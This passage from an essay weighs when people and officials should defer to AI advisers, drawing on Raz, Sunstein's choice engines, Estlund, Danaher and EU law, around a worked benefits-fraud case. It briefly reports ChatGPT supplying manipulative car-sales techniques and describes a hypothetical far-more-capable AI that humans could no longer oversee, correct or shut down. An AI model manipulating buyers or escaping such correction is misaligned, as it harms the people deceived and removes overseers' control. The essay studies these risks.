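She does need some way to find out whether following it is wise. Raz also requires that people be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate, and Placani, in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, thinks this requirement causes trouble for his theory. Meeting it is also a practical problem for anyone with an AI adviser. An insurer can compare a machine's verdicts with what investigators later discover. A saver learns how good her pension advice was only after thirty or forty years, when the system that gave it will be long gone. People may never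 agree on whether advice about leaving a job or a marriage was good.

### Replacing one's own judgment or adding to it

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, asks how a user should treat an AI system that really is in a better position to know. One answer, which Lange calls AI Preemptionism, applies pre-emption to belief, so the system's output replaces the user's reasons. The argument for it is that if the system has a better track record than the user, any compromise between its output and her judgment will make her less accurate than full deference would.

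The insurance assessor from the earlier example can test this argument. The machine is right about 95% of claims and she is right about 85%, and suppose again that they make their mistakes independently. Over 2,000 claims they will disagree about 370. The machine will be right in 285 of these cases and she will be right in 85. Here is how she does under four policies:

| What she does when they disagree | Correct decisions in 2,000 |
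|---|---|
| Follows her own view every time | 1,700 |
| Follows her own view half the time, at random | 1,800 |
| Follows the machine every time | 1,900 |
| Follows the machine except in 40 cases where she has information it lacked, and is right in 30 of them | 1,920 |

The track-record argument succeeds against the first two policies but fails against the last, where she beats the machine because she can pick out the disagreements in which she is likely to be right. If she were right in fewer than 20 of the 40 cases, her exceptions would do harm. People who feel sure that their case is special are often wrong.

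Even if she always follows the machine, she has a reason to keep forming her own view. When she and the machine agree, their verdict is about 99% likely to be correct, but when they disagree, the machine's verdict is only 77% likely to be correct. She could send the claims they disagree on to a colleague. If she did not judge the claims herself, she would not know which ones to send.

Lange rejects pre-emption for related reasons, and thinks the usual objections to it are stronger for AI than for human experts. Users who know a system's record may assume that it has already considered whatever they know. The system does not hesitate or show self-doubt in the way that might alert a patient to an unsure doctor. And a doctor who drops her own reasoning in favour of an unexplained output has nothing to put in its place. Lange would have users treat the output as a weighty reason alongside their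 own. They should defer by default, but withhold or revisit their deference in four situations:

- the question lies outside the area in which the system has been validated
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors
- a comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees
- the user has reasons of her own that the system plausibly did not consider

*Against Deference to Authority* similarly argues that people can do well by forming breakable habits of obeying the law, without treating its commands as a reason to shut out their own judgment.

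Lange expects this rule to protect experts from losing their skills, since they must stay alert for exceptions. This seems optimistic, because the assessor would still defer on most claims and so get less practice at the skill she needs to spot exceptions. She would need the practice cases as well as the rule. Lange's other practical conclusion, that few AI systems qualify for default deference, is more secure. To qualify, a system needs sustained accuracy in its field, continuing checks on its reliability and some way for users to notice when it has gone wrong. Narrow medical imaging systems that have been through clinical validation come close. Greater capability alone would not meet these requirements, since two of them concern the checks around the system.

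### Choice engines

Cass Sunstein's case for delegation is more hopeful and concerns consumers more than experts. In *Liberal AI*, published in February, Sunstein (2026) argued that AI can serve the liberal commitment to freedom of choice. As the Cosmos Institute essay reconstructs it, his argument begins with Mill and the economist Friedrich Hayek, who defended free choice largely on the ground that people know their own situations best. AI weakens that defense because it can know more than a consumer does about the products, her habitual mistakes and what she will want next year. A choice engine can therefore steer her toward an option that leaves her better off while keeping every other option open.

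Sunstein (2024), in *Brave New World?*, bases the case for such engines on the failures of cruder methods. Calorie labels seem to have more effect on people who have no trouble controlling what they eat than on the people they were meant to help. Graphic warnings on sugary drinks have the same defect, and the average person in one large sample would have paid about a dollar not to see them. Home energy reports save households money on average, yet some households would pay not to receive them. A policy can therefore push average behaviour in the right direction and still make people worse off overall. Tailoring policies to individuals would avoid much of this, and AI makes that easy.

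The simplest choice engine is a filter. Someone who wants a laptop that costs under $1,200, weighs less than three pounds and runs for eight hours gets a short list. Sunstein, who knows a lot about dogs, asked ChatGPT which large dog would suit a suburban house, and its answer almost perfectly matched his own tastes. A more ambitious engine corrects mistakes. Some car buyers would refuse to pay $800 more for a car that saves $8,000 in fuel over ten years, and Sunstein attributes such choices to present bias, the tendency to give later costs too little weight. For that buyer, an engine could include fuel costs when it labels three cars Good, Better and Best. It could also put a price per ton of carbon on the harm that emissions do to other people, and show the ranking with and without that harm.

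Sunstein grades engines by how strongly they steer choices. A mild one recommends options. A moderately paternalistic one adds obstacles to options it rates as bad, such as extra clicks or a question asking whether the buyer is sure. A highly paternalistic one forbids the other options or makes them very difficult to choose. Sunstein mostly defends the gentler designs, but he treats freedom of choice as a presumption that large enough welfare gains can override. So even in principle, his view does not guarantee the opt-out that is supposed to make this kind of steering compatible with freedom.

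Sunstein also describes several risks. An engine that has only a buyer's age and income may give everyone much the same advice. Language models show some human biases and may have others that nobody has named. The people who build or run an engine may want the buyer's money. When he asked ChatGPT for a manipulative guide to selling an expensive car, it supplied ten techniques, including a decoy model to make the target car look like good value, and added remarks about ethics that a seller could easily ignore. He wants consumer protection law to cover such engines, possibly with bans on hidden fees and on options clearly worse than others on offer.

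These safeguards address bad engines, but not the loss of practice that might come from using a good one. That loss matters if, as Mill argued, people develop judgment by choosing. Sunstein is aware of this side of Mill. The Cosmos Institute essay quotes his remark that the words of *On Liberty* are about knowledge "but the music is romantic". His defence relies on Mill's argument about knowledge.

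### The moral case for deference

A saver who ignores good advice mostly harms herself. A stronger argument for deference concerns decisions that affect other people, where a preference for deciding unaided can look self-indulgent. Cosmos Institute's *Live by the Claude, Die by the Claude* presents this argument fairly before rejecting it. The argument starts from the "outside view", the practice of trusting broad patterns and base rates over one's own impression of a case. Insurers and engineers already work this way. A defender of moral deference would extend the practice to questions of right and wrong, where each person's impression favours whoever is nearby.

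Scale is the clearest example. People respond more to one identifiable victim than to thousands of statistical ones, and they discount harms far in the future. A donor who has seen a photograph of a sick child may pay for that child's treatment when the same money would have treated ten children elsewhere. If an AI system would reliably direct her money to the ten, nine fewer children are treated when she insists on choosing for herself. She can say that it was her money and her choice, but that is a weak justification for leaving more children untreated.

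Human judges and officials also make errors unrelated to scale. In the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Ethics in AI Fifth Annual Lecture*, given in Oxford in May, Sunstein considered the possibility that AI could overcome human errors that produce discrimination and unfairness. He did not claim that it could remove the randomness and contingency in people's lives, which liberal thinkers also regard as a problem of justice.

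The case for deference is strongest in coordination problems, where everyone can lose by choosing freely even if nobody makes a mistake. For example, 100 drivers might cross a river each morning by either a ring road or a bridge. The ring road takes 60 minutes however many drivers use it. The bridge takes 0.6 minutes for each car on it, so it takes 60 minutes if all 100 use it. When drivers choose for themselves, they all take the bridge, since none can do better by switching. A routing system that sends 50 drivers each way cuts the bridge journey to 30 minutes and leaves the ring road at 60. If it rotates drivers between the two routes, each averages 45 minutes.

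Every driver here does better by following the system than by deciding alone, and hardly anyone thinks it important to choose her own road to work, so the system passes both of Raz's tests. But letting drivers opt out would undermine the system. Any driver sent to the ring road could cross the bridge instead in about 31 minutes, and if they all did this, the trip would take 60 minutes again. The coordination argument therefore supports something closer to binding authority than to a choice engine, and the Cosmos Institute essay compares it to Hobbes's case for a sovereign. The argument does not show that the authority must be a machine, because the drivers could vote for a rota worked out by a computer and enforce it on themselves.

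The argument for delegation is weakest in its most ambitious use, which is deciding what people should aim for. Some philosophers think people are so confused about morality that they have almost no idea what the best achievable future would look like, and a defender of deference may conclude that a better reasoner should work it out for them. The essay replies that people this uncertain have no good reason to be confident in the rule they would give the machine, such as maximising expected value. The donor's case avoids this problem because almost everyone agrees that treating ten children is better than treating one. When people disagree about what to aim for, a system's superior reasoning gives them no neutral way to tell whether its conclusions are better than theirs.

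### Who defines the unbiased chooser?

The same difficulty arises for a single consumer. A choice engine is guided by what a well-informed, unbiased version of its user would choose. McCord mainly objects that someone has to decide what this imaginary person is like. A man who eats salad all day and then cake at ten at night may be failing to control himself, or he may think he has earned the cake. The data fit both explanations. If the engine picks one, it sets the standard by which it then judges his choices, and he experiences the result as help.

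Sunstein's own example shows how much can depend on this decision. He cites Gillingham and colleagues, who found that car buyers value a dollar of future fuel costs at between 16 and 39 cents, which looks like present bias. Other research he cites found that buyers respond to petrol prices, and that telling them more about fuel economy does not change which car they buy, which looks more like a preference. Under President Obama, the US Department of Transportation projected $633 billion in benefits from its fuel economy standards, including $529 billion that drivers would save on fuel. On a standard economic view, it is unclear whether these savings should count at all, because buyers could already have had them by choosing different cars and may have cared more about size or speed. Labelling a car Best requires a position on this dispute, which the engine's user will probably never hear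 about.

It also requires a position on what a person owes her future self. Sunstein assumes that a rational person adds up her well-being over her whole life, with some reasonable discounting. He acknowledges that someone who considers her next-year self a different person might disagree.

Letting users state their own values helps a good deal. For example, Sunstein's engines could ask a buyer whether to count emissions. But he also considers two versions of an engine, a simple one and one that tells the user everything, and suggests that AI might assign people to whichever they would choose if they were informed and unbiased. The engine would then decide how much to show users based on its own model of that choice.

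His best reply predates choice engines. In *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction*, a response to critics of nudging, Sunstein (2016) complains that the debate is too abstract and offers some cases about a man called Jones. In one, he picks a health plan that is worse than the alternative in several respects and better in none. In another, he pays his credit card bills late because he is busy and forgets. We can see that Jones has gone wrong without a theory of the ideal chooser. Sunstein thinks hard cases call for more thought but do not justify scepticism about the whole project.

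The reply succeeds for Jones, but it also shows where the easy cases stop:

| Choice | What would make it a mistake | Who has to supply the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Jones takes a health plan that is worse in several respects and better in none | Almost any preference he might have about health plans | Nobody |
| Jones forgets to pay his credit card bill | He wanted to pay on time | Jones |
| Jones spends five years putting off a retirement plan that he considers an excellent idea | His own opinion of the plan | Jones |
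| A buyer picks a faster car that will cost thousands more in fuel | The later money matters more than she is allowing | The buyer, if anyone asks her, and otherwise the engine |
| A man eats cake at ten at night | He would be better off without it | The man, if anyone asks him, and otherwise the engine |

In the first three rows, a choice engine gives people more of what they want by any reasonable account, and McCord's objection has little force. Many everyday losses are of this kind. In the last two rows the objection stands, and asking people what they want only partly answers it, because some of them won't know. Sunstein grants that people may form their preferences while choosing. McCord makes a similar point through Hayek, who held that much practical knowledge arises only as people act and live with the results. If a buyer would find out what she wanted from a car by driving six of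 them, an engine has no preference to detect beforehand.

Sunstein and his co-author Richard Thaler say a nudge should make choosers better off "as judged by themselves". This lets the person set the standard, as McCord wants. The test works well for someone's first few recommendations, but after ten years of them, the engine may have strongly influenced her judgment of whether she is better off. She could guard against this by writing down what she cares about before she starts and occasionally comparing the engine's advice with the list. But people's values also change for good reasons, and she can't tell from the list whether a change came from her own experience or from the engine.

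### Steering that nobody else sees

Koralus objects to the personalisation of nudges, which was supposed to be their main improvement on warning labels. Everyone sees the same label on a bottle, so people can argue about it. If one shopper sees a warning about sugar and her neighbour doesn't, they have no shared experience on which to base a complaint. At the extreme, citizens would share only a general notice that their AI may contain nudges in the public interest, which would be about as useful as a cookie banner. Koralus regards personalised nudges as a problem by Sunstein's own standards, because Sunstein holds that officials owe citizens transparency.

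Regulators could recover some of what is lost by testing an engine with thousands of invented customers and publishing the patterns, which might reveal a bias that no single shopper would have noticed. But specialists would hold the evidence, and the public would have to rely on them to examine it.

Koralus also asks whose agent the engine is, and argues that many personalised versions of existing nudges make sense only if somebody other than the user has significant control over it. Hardly anyone would pay for a personal assistant that showed them gruesome pictures whenever they reached for a soft drink. This argument seems right for gruesome pictures but less so for reminders, which people already set for themselves.

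Sunstein replies to such critics that steering is unavoidable. Every shop displays some products first, and viewers are more likely to pick television channel 3 than channel 150. Contract law is full of default rules that most people never read. A satellite navigation device also steers drivers, and it helps them get where they want to go. People always choose from options that are arranged in some way, so in his view the arrangement may as well be helpful.

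Koralus replies that this stretches the word "architecture". Many old towns grew without a plan, and calling their layout urban planning would hide the difference between a street that people wore down by walking and one that an official drew. A liberal government also has to distinguish between what it does and what it leaves alone. Both points are fair when the subject is custom or the weather, but they are weaker for AI advisers, because a company has to train an adviser and decide what it will rank and how. Sunstein's argument is therefore stronger for AI than it was for cafeterias, but it supports only the claim that someone will shape the options. It doesn't follow that a government or a single company should shape them for everyone, when users could choose among several advisers or set the ranking rules themselves.

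The limits of people's attention also support Sunstein's view. Some critics of nudging wanted people to make an active choice whenever they met a default. Sunstein calls this far too cumbersome and points out that forcing people to choose when they would rather not can itself be paternalistic. A phone that asked its owner to approve every setting would be close to unusable. Koralus concedes the point. Defaults save people's attention for choices that matter more, as long as people don't delegate those too.

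People seem to distinguish between the two sorts of choice. Sunstein discusses a survey in which Hagman and colleagues asked 952 people in Sweden and the United States about eight nudges. Most respondents in both countries approved of moving the healthy food in a cafeteria to eye level. But only 43% of the Americans accepted a rule that would make everyone an organ donor unless they opted out, and only 46% accepted an automatic climate charge on flights. Sunstein suspects that people don't want anyone to exploit their inertia when a decision is morally sensitive or expensive, which is close to Raz's independence condition. More than 60% of the Swedes accepted both defaults, however, so an engine that served both countries could not rely on a single list of the choices people want to make for themselves.

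## The claim to be judged by an answerable human

A benefits officer who follows a program risks someone else's money, whereas a saver who follows a pension adviser mostly risks her own. People who happily delegate their own affairs might still object if an officer stopped their income on a program's recommendation, even if the program was rarely wrong. They could argue that anyone who exercises power over others must be answerable to them, by giving them reasons for the decision and bearing the consequences if it was a bad one. On this view, a human should make such decisions even when a program would make them more accurately.

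Suppose a cleaner receives housing support. Her bank records show €400 arriving from her brother every month for a year, and the benefits office's AI system classifies the €4,800 as income she failed to declare. It recommends stopping her support and reclaiming a year of payments. She says the money is for their mother's care and that she withdraws it in cash and passes it on. The system is correct on 95% of disputed claims, while officers working without it are correct on 90%. An officer must decide whether to accept its recommendation.

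### Deciding for oneself and for others

Thomas Smith's essay on judgment, outlined in Legal Theory Blog, gives different grounds for human judgment in private and official decisions. In a person's own affairs, taking part in the decision has a value that she may weigh for herself. A patient may accept slightly worse odds to choose her own treatment, or decide that the odds matter more than choosing.

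An official who decides for other people cannot reason this way. If the officer overrules a better machine because he values using his own judgment, the cleaner bears the consequences. Smith therefore bases the case for human decision on the person affected, who has a claim to a decision by an answerable office. In court, this claim belongs to the litigant, not the judge, so judicial independence doesn't excuse a judge who ignores good analysis. An officer also cannot waive the claim to save time, though the claimant perhaps can.

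### Adopting an analysis

Smith holds that a judge must adopt a machine's analysis, "not merely sign it". The difference already matters. Ehrlich (2026), in *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?*, writes that generative AI can read the briefs in an appeal, analyse the legal issues and draft an opinion, and that overburdened courts will probably be unable to resist using it. A judge could reasonably be said to adopt an analysis if she has worked through it, could defend it against the losing side's best argument, and would have decided differently if it had failed to persuade her. The difference can't be who wrote the text, because judges have long signed opinions that their clerks drafted.

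This removes much of the conflict between accuracy and answerability. A judge could agree with the machine in every case and still be answerable, as long as its reasons convinced her each time. But some conflict remains. Suppose the benefits system infers from thousands of weak signals that the cleaner is keeping the money, and no officer can follow the inference. An officer who confirms the result anyway hasn't judged the case himself, but if he insists on reasons he can follow, he will be wrong more often.

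An analysis can also influence a judge before she starts to weigh it. Daily Journal's *The art of judging in the era of AI* concedes that a forceful brief or a clerk's memo can narrow the options a judge considers. It argues that AI does this with more authority, and cites 2019 experiments in which people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm.

Smith identifies a further danger at an earlier stage, when a system prepares the record and so determines which questions reach the official. The benefits system might send the officer a one-page summary headed "undeclared income", with twelve payments and a total for him to confirm. He adds up the payments carefully, gets €4,800 and confirms it. He has used his own judgment on the question he was given, but the cleaner disputes whether money that she passes on is income at all, and nobody asked him that. Smith says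 that reviewing outcomes cannot detect this danger. For example, an auditor who compared the decision with the summary would find nothing wrong. The office could let claimants read the summary and add their own questions before an officer sees it.

### Knowing better and being in charge

The democratic argument for human decisions is about who has the right to rule. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2009) answers the ancient objection that voting on laws is as stupid as voting on a medical treatment when a few people know what to do. He argues that a doctor's right to treat a patient comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most citizens never consented to their government, so its authority needs another basis, and expertise alone cannot provide it. He calls inferring authority from knowledge the "expert/boss fallacy", because being correct about what to do leaves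 open "what makes you boss".

Estlund himself answers that a justification for coercing people must be acceptable to every qualified point of view. He disqualifies crazy and vicious views, such as the belief that one race should rule the others, but not every mistaken view. Even if the pope had direct access to God's will, a state could not justify coercing atheists by appealing to Catholic doctrine.

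Accuracy still matters to Estlund. If fairness were enough, a country could replace elections with a coin toss, which treats everyone equally and costs much less. He compares democracy to a jury trial. A guilty verdict obliges the jailer to hold the prisoner even if the jury was wrong, but only because trials are reasonably good at separating the guilty from the innocent. A legitimate procedure should be the most accurate of those acceptable to every qualified view, even if a more accurate one is possible.

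A machine could pass this test. If independent testers had checked a system and published its record, every qualified view might accept it for a narrow question, such as whether two bank accounts belong to the same person. Estlund's theory could then favour the machine. It would be much harder for a machine to qualify to decide whether money for a mother's care should count as income, because reasonable people disagree about the right answer and therefore about what would show that a machine gets it right.

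Estlund debated these points with the economist Bryan Caplan in Cato Unbound in 2006. In *On Bosses*, Estlund conceded that a majority bosses people as much as a panel of expert economists would, and that some bosses are legitimate. Caplan replied in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* that "because I know best" is a far better reason than "because there are more of us". He also suspected that Estlund's test comes close to assuming democracy in order to defend it. His suspicion has some force because the result depends heavily on which views Estlund disqualifies.

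*Authority and Expertise* reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Like Raz, it asks whether an expert's directives help people act on reasons they already have. It argues that in a society with deep disagreements, citizens normally either have no reason to make a policy of obeying experts or have reason to obey different ones, so no single expert gains authority over everyone.

### The threat of algocracy

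John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, extends Estlund's worry from experts to machines. An algocracy is a system of government in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and so limit how people can take part in those decisions. Danaher uses the word neutrally. He argues that legitimate procedures must let people participate in decisions and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy by reducing both. Unlike the more familiar worry about privacy, this one would apply even if people had agreed to share all their data.

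Amazon's warehouses illustrate the process. An algorithm puts each item wherever there is shelf space, so unrelated products end up side by side, and workers need another algorithm to find anything. They know what the system is for but could not follow how it works. Danaher doesn't think this level of understanding is enough when a state coerces people. Someone facing a tax investigation should know that the system picks out likely evaders and also be able to examine the factors behind the investigation.

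Danaher sees three obstacles to explaining such systems. Companies and governments keep their algorithms secret. Machine-learning systems develop their own rules, which their builders often cannot explain. And results usually come from many programs working together. Even if specialists could understand these systems, ordinary citizens would have to trust the specialists, which would bring back rule by experts.

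Danaher also doubts that giving each citizen a personal AI assistant would solve the problem. In human-computer chess teams, he notes, top-ranked players could be a handicap because they second-guessed the computer too often. Success seemed to require deferring to it more, so citizens might end up following their assistants' advice instead of understanding the government's decisions. But he doesn't recommend dismantling algocratic systems, because their benefits, such as better tax collection, may justify some loss of participation.

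*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* objects that opacity alone does not make a government illegitimate. It argues that opacity matters because it leads to violations of duties that rulers owe the public, and that algorithms don't seem to have such duties. This objection makes little difference to the cleaner's case, because the benefits office owes her reasons whichever tools it uses. It would matter more under a government in which no human office was answerable for the machine's decisions.

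### Power that is kind but unchecked

In republican political theory (unrelated to the American party), power is also a concern when nobody misuses it. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, applies the work of the philosopher Philip Pettit to AI. Pettit defines freedom as non-domination, so a person is unfree if someone else can interfere with them arbitrarily, even if no one ever does. The traditional example is a slave with a kind master. The slave may live undisturbed for years, but only as long as the master chooses.

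A perfectly accurate benefits system could dominate claimants in this sense if nobody could challenge it. Even if the system never treated her wrongly, the cleaner might change how she lives, asking her brother to stop sending money or avoiding unusual purchases, because she doesn't know what it would flag as suspicious.

But this argument applies to human officials too. An officer with unlimited discretion dominates the people whose income he controls, and an automated system that tribunals can overrule and parliament can switch off might dominate them less. Pettit holds that state coercion avoids domination only if citizens share equal control over those in power. That supports rights of appeal and a power to shut systems down more directly than it supports having a human make every decision.

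Rost asks whether such control could survive if an AI system were far more capable than the people it governed. He assesses this imagined case on six dimensions, including accountability and the ability to correct or shut down the system, and finds structural failures on four. He thinks better institutions might limit the system's scope and make the arrangement more resilient, but he sees no institutional remedy for the failures of public justification and non-domination, because people can't contest interference if they can't tell whether it is arbitrary. Safeguards that normally work independently would also start to fail together, since they all rely on people's ability to oversee the system. Today's benefits systems differ from this case because a tribunal can still examine twelve bank transfers.

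### Limits on what officials may delegate

Governments already delegate decisions to agencies that know more than the legislatures and courts overseeing them. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, looks for lessons in US administrative law, which has long dealt with agencies that are more expert than their overseers and may drift from their purpose. Caputo is mainly interested in using AI to help govern AI, for example by proposing when a company should run a full risk evaluation. But several of the rules could also apply to a benefits office:

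- Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must be extremely explicit when it delegates a question of major importance.
- An agency must consider the whole record and give its true reasons, which rules out justifications invented afterwards.
- People affected by a decision must have notice and a chance to be heard, partly because they often know things the agency doesn't.

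Caputo suggests that some decisions, such as the military use of autonomous AI, might need human design or significant human instruction and oversight. But he also says that relying on others' expertise is not always a bad idea.

Under these rules, the legislature would have to define income, the system would have to consider the cleaner's explanation, and the office would have to tell her the real reason for its decision. The last requirement is the hardest to meet, because a language model can write a plausible reason for almost any verdict. Caputo thinks tools for inspecting AI systems could eventually let people learn more about a machine's reasons than they can about a human official's. Courts also check agencies without matching their expertise, which makes Danaher's dilemma between opaque machines and rule by experts look less severe.

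*Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, which proposes the Non-Delegable Core, sets a stricter limit. In the 1970s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued that computers should never make certain decisions because they lack compassion and wisdom. The paper leaves open whether machines lack these qualities and bases its limit on who can bear responsibility. A system can have what the paper calls "answerability", since officials can log its outputs and inspect its reasoning. It cannot have "accountability", since it cannot bear responsibility as a person subject to sanction or removal can. Smith's answerable office would need both.

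The paper replies to three objections. The first is that humans remain in charge because they wrote the rules. The paper answers that the core consists of decisions for which nobody can write adequate rules in advance. The second is that one AI system could review another, but the paper replies that the chain of responsibility would still not end with a person. The third, which the paper considers the strongest, is that a good algorithm can be more consistent than a human bureaucracy and easier to inspect and contest. The paper accepts this but says that these improvements do not settle who answers for the decision.

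This reply is less convincing for routine decisions. The paper itself describes the traditional minister, who is responsible for every decision made under her authority, though she never sees most of them. She could presumably answer for an automated system in the same way and resign if it failed. The paper's first reply, that rules don't cover every case, is a better reason for a human to take part in each decision. The people who wrote the income rules may never have thought about a daughter who passes on money for her mother's care.

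The paper also warns that pressure to delegate grows as systems improve, because officials find it harder to second-guess them. It cites Australia's Robodebt scheme, in which the government gradually removed human review of automated debt notices. Hundreds of thousands of the debts turned out to be unlawful, and it took a Royal Commission to establish who was accountable. Robodebt shows how badly claimants can fare when a faulty system runs without review, but it is weaker evidence that they need a human when the system is reliable.

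Ramos-Zaga's *Normative Principles for the Legal Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* makes the stronger claim that moral judgment belongs only to humans, because artificial systems lack conscious inner lives and genuine intentions. If this is right, greater accuracy could never qualify a machine to make a moral judgment. But unlike the Non-Delegable Core, the claim depends on a disputed theory of mind. It also doesn't explain why a hurried decision by a conscious officer would serve the cleaner better than a careful analysis by an unconscious machine.

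### How the law expresses the claim

European law has included a version of the claim since 1995, when a data protection directive gave people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the directive in 2018, keeps this right for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for decisions necessary for a contract, based on explicit consent or authorised by law. Under the contract and consent exceptions, a person can still demand human intervention, express her view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own suitable safeguards.

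The word "solely" could make Article 22 easy to avoid, because an organisation could employ someone to approve whatever the machine recommends. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice limited a related loophole in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA. The agency argued that it only produced scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would be a gap in legal protection, since the lender usually couldn't explain the score and the agency wouldn't have to. By the same reasoning, a benefits system might count as making decisions if officers nearly always followed its recommendations.

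The EU's AI Act approaches the problem through the abilities of the person overseeing the machine. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to:

- interpret its output correctly
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on it too much
- disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

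High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits. Article 14 does not apply to them yet. It was due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it, citing delays in preparing technical standards and national enforcement bodies. The new date for the group that includes benefits systems is 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. Until then, the cleaner would have to rely on Article 22 and her country's administrative law.

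The 2026 regulation also relaxed the requirement that organisations providing or using AI ensure their staff have sufficient AI literacy. They must now only take measures to support its development. *Automation bias in the AI Act* finds a related weakness in Article 14, which relies heavily on providers, although the setting where people use a system can also cause over-reliance. A provider can warn officers about automation bias, but it can't give them more time for each case.

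Article 14 gives overseers the power to reject a machine's output, but it does not require them to form their own judgment. The Stimson Center's *Don't Tread on Me* goes a little further. It proposes a US federal law requiring an identifiable human to review every life-altering AI decision and document the reasons for approving or rejecting it. Requiring reasons for approval would address Smith's complaint about institutions that demand justification only from those who depart from a recommendation, though an officer could still paste in the machine's reasons.

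The Stimson Center's main example is COMPAS, software that forecasts reoffending and informs sentencing and parole in some US courts. The Wisconsin Supreme Court acknowledged that the software was opaque but rejected a challenge to its use. Researchers found that COMPAS favoured jail over bail because it put more weight on preventing reoffending than on avoiding unnecessary detention. That weighting is a value judgment that defendants and legislators could dispute if they knew about it.

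### The cleaner's case from both sides

A defender of automated decisions can point to the faults of human officials. The officer may distrust the cleaner because of her accent, then write down other reasons and believe them himself. Danaher discusses an argument by the legal scholar Tal Zarsky that automation can protect minorities by limiting human discretion. Zarsky also suggests that some unease about algorithms comes from a privileged majority that benefits from officials' bias. Danaher stops short of endorsing this because programmers can build their own biases into a system. Caputo notes that algorithms may make better bail decisions than biased or inattentive judges, and that a fault in an algorithm can be easier to fix once someone finds it.

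Defenders of human judgment reply that officials can recognise a situation that the system's designers did not foresee. In the UOC interview *Common sense is the great difference between human and artificial intelligence*, the philosopher Daniel Innerarity describes a Dutch benefits system that treated mistakes by migrants with poor Dutch as fraud, and says a human would have understood immediately. This seems too generous, because an official who is able to understand someone's explanation may not try. In the Netherlands' childcare benefits scandal, officials pursued thousands of families for repayments they could not afford, and judges upheld the policy for years.

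The cleaner might also prefer the more accurate decision-maker. Suppose the office handles 1,000 disputed claims a year, of which 610 are valid. The table compares three ways of deciding them, using invented numbers that match the accuracy rates above. In the last row, every refused claimant gets a fresh hearing before an officer, whose mistakes are independent of the system's.

| Who decides | Valid claims refused | Invalid claims paid | Total errors |
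|---|---|---|---|
| Officers alone | 61 | 39 | 100 |
| The system alone | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| The system, with an officer hearing every refusal | 3 | 57 | 60 |

If officers decided everything, there would be 50 more errors than with the system alone, and about twice as many people would wrongly lose their support. It would be hard to console them by saying that a human had made the decision. A right to a hearing would add only ten errors overall and cut wrongful refusals from 30 to 3, because officers correct most of the system's mistakes against claimants while making some new ones in their favour. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to evict a family wrongly than to pay one wrongly, which total accuracy does not measure.

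If officers signed every recommendation without judging for themselves, the hearings would add delay and correct none of the system's 30 wrongful refusals. Experiments have measured how well human reviewers do in practice.

At a hearing, the cleaner could explain where the money goes, and the officer could ask for her mother's care bills. A defender of the machine could fairly reply that a better system could also request the bills, take her explanation into account and give reasons that a tribunal could check. Part of the case for human officials is therefore a case against badly designed systems. But someone would still have to decide whether money she passes on counts as income, and take responsibility if the decision was unjust. Smith counts this as part of what the cleaner is entitled to, while people who judge a procedure only by its results will see little value in it if she gets the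 right answer.

If the claim to a human decision belongs to the person being judged, she could perhaps waive it. An office could offer everyone a quick automated decision and a hearing on request, and most people who were approved would never ask for a hearing. But if a hearing took four months and her rent was due on Friday, she would have little choice but to accept the automated decision. She also can't waive other people's interest in competent hearings. If too few people asked for hearings, officers would get little practice at conducting them.

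## The objection that no one was ever sovereign

The cleaner wants an officer to judge her case himself, and the saver may want to judge pension funds for herself. Both wishes seem to assume that people start out with a judgment of their own that a machine could displace. Some critics doubt this. The officer got his idea of income from a manual and from colleagues. The saver learned to fear debt from her parents, and she believes what her bank says about compound interest without ever having checked the formula. If people have always relied on others for their values and their facts, it seems that nobody has ever been sovereign and that an AI adviser is just one more influence.

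### Relationships that make people autonomous

Feminist philosophers developed one version of this objection by attacking the ideal of the self-made man. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, early feminist writers distrusted the whole notion of autonomy because it seemed to be based on an ideal of needing nobody. Later writers kept the notion but dropped self-sufficiency from it. *Relational autonomy* (Mackenzie and Stoljar, 2000) collects essays on how oppression can impair a person's capacity for self-rule. Baumann (2008) quotes Mackenzie and Stoljar as saying that relational accounts share a conviction that people form their identities within social relationships, under the influence of factors such as class and gender. Baumann adds that philosophers now mostly agree that autonomy has social conditions but disagree about what they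 are.

On a causal account, relationships produce the capacity for self-rule. A child learns to weigh reasons by arguing with parents and teachers, and as an adult she can do it alone. On a constitutive account, relationships are part of self-rule itself, so a person can lack it whatever her state of mind. Marina Oshana, for example, thinks autonomy requires real power over the important affairs of one's life. A medieval serf who had thought hard about his position and sincerely approved of it would still not meet this condition, because his lord controlled how he lived.

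If either account is right, relying on an AI system is not bad in itself. A shy student who rehearses an argument with a chatbot may speak up in a seminar for the first time. But much of this literature is about why some kinds of reliance do undermine people, and one of its best-known examples is Thomas Hill's Deferential Wife. She wears the clothes her husband prefers, moves to a new city for his job and forms hardly any interests of her own, and she is content with this. On Harry Frankfurt's account, a person is autonomous if she wholeheartedly identifies with what she wants, so the wife seems to be autonomous. Andrea Westlund thinks she almost certainly isn't, because an autonomous person must be disposed to answer for her commitments when others challenge them, and the wife would give her husband's answers instead of her own.

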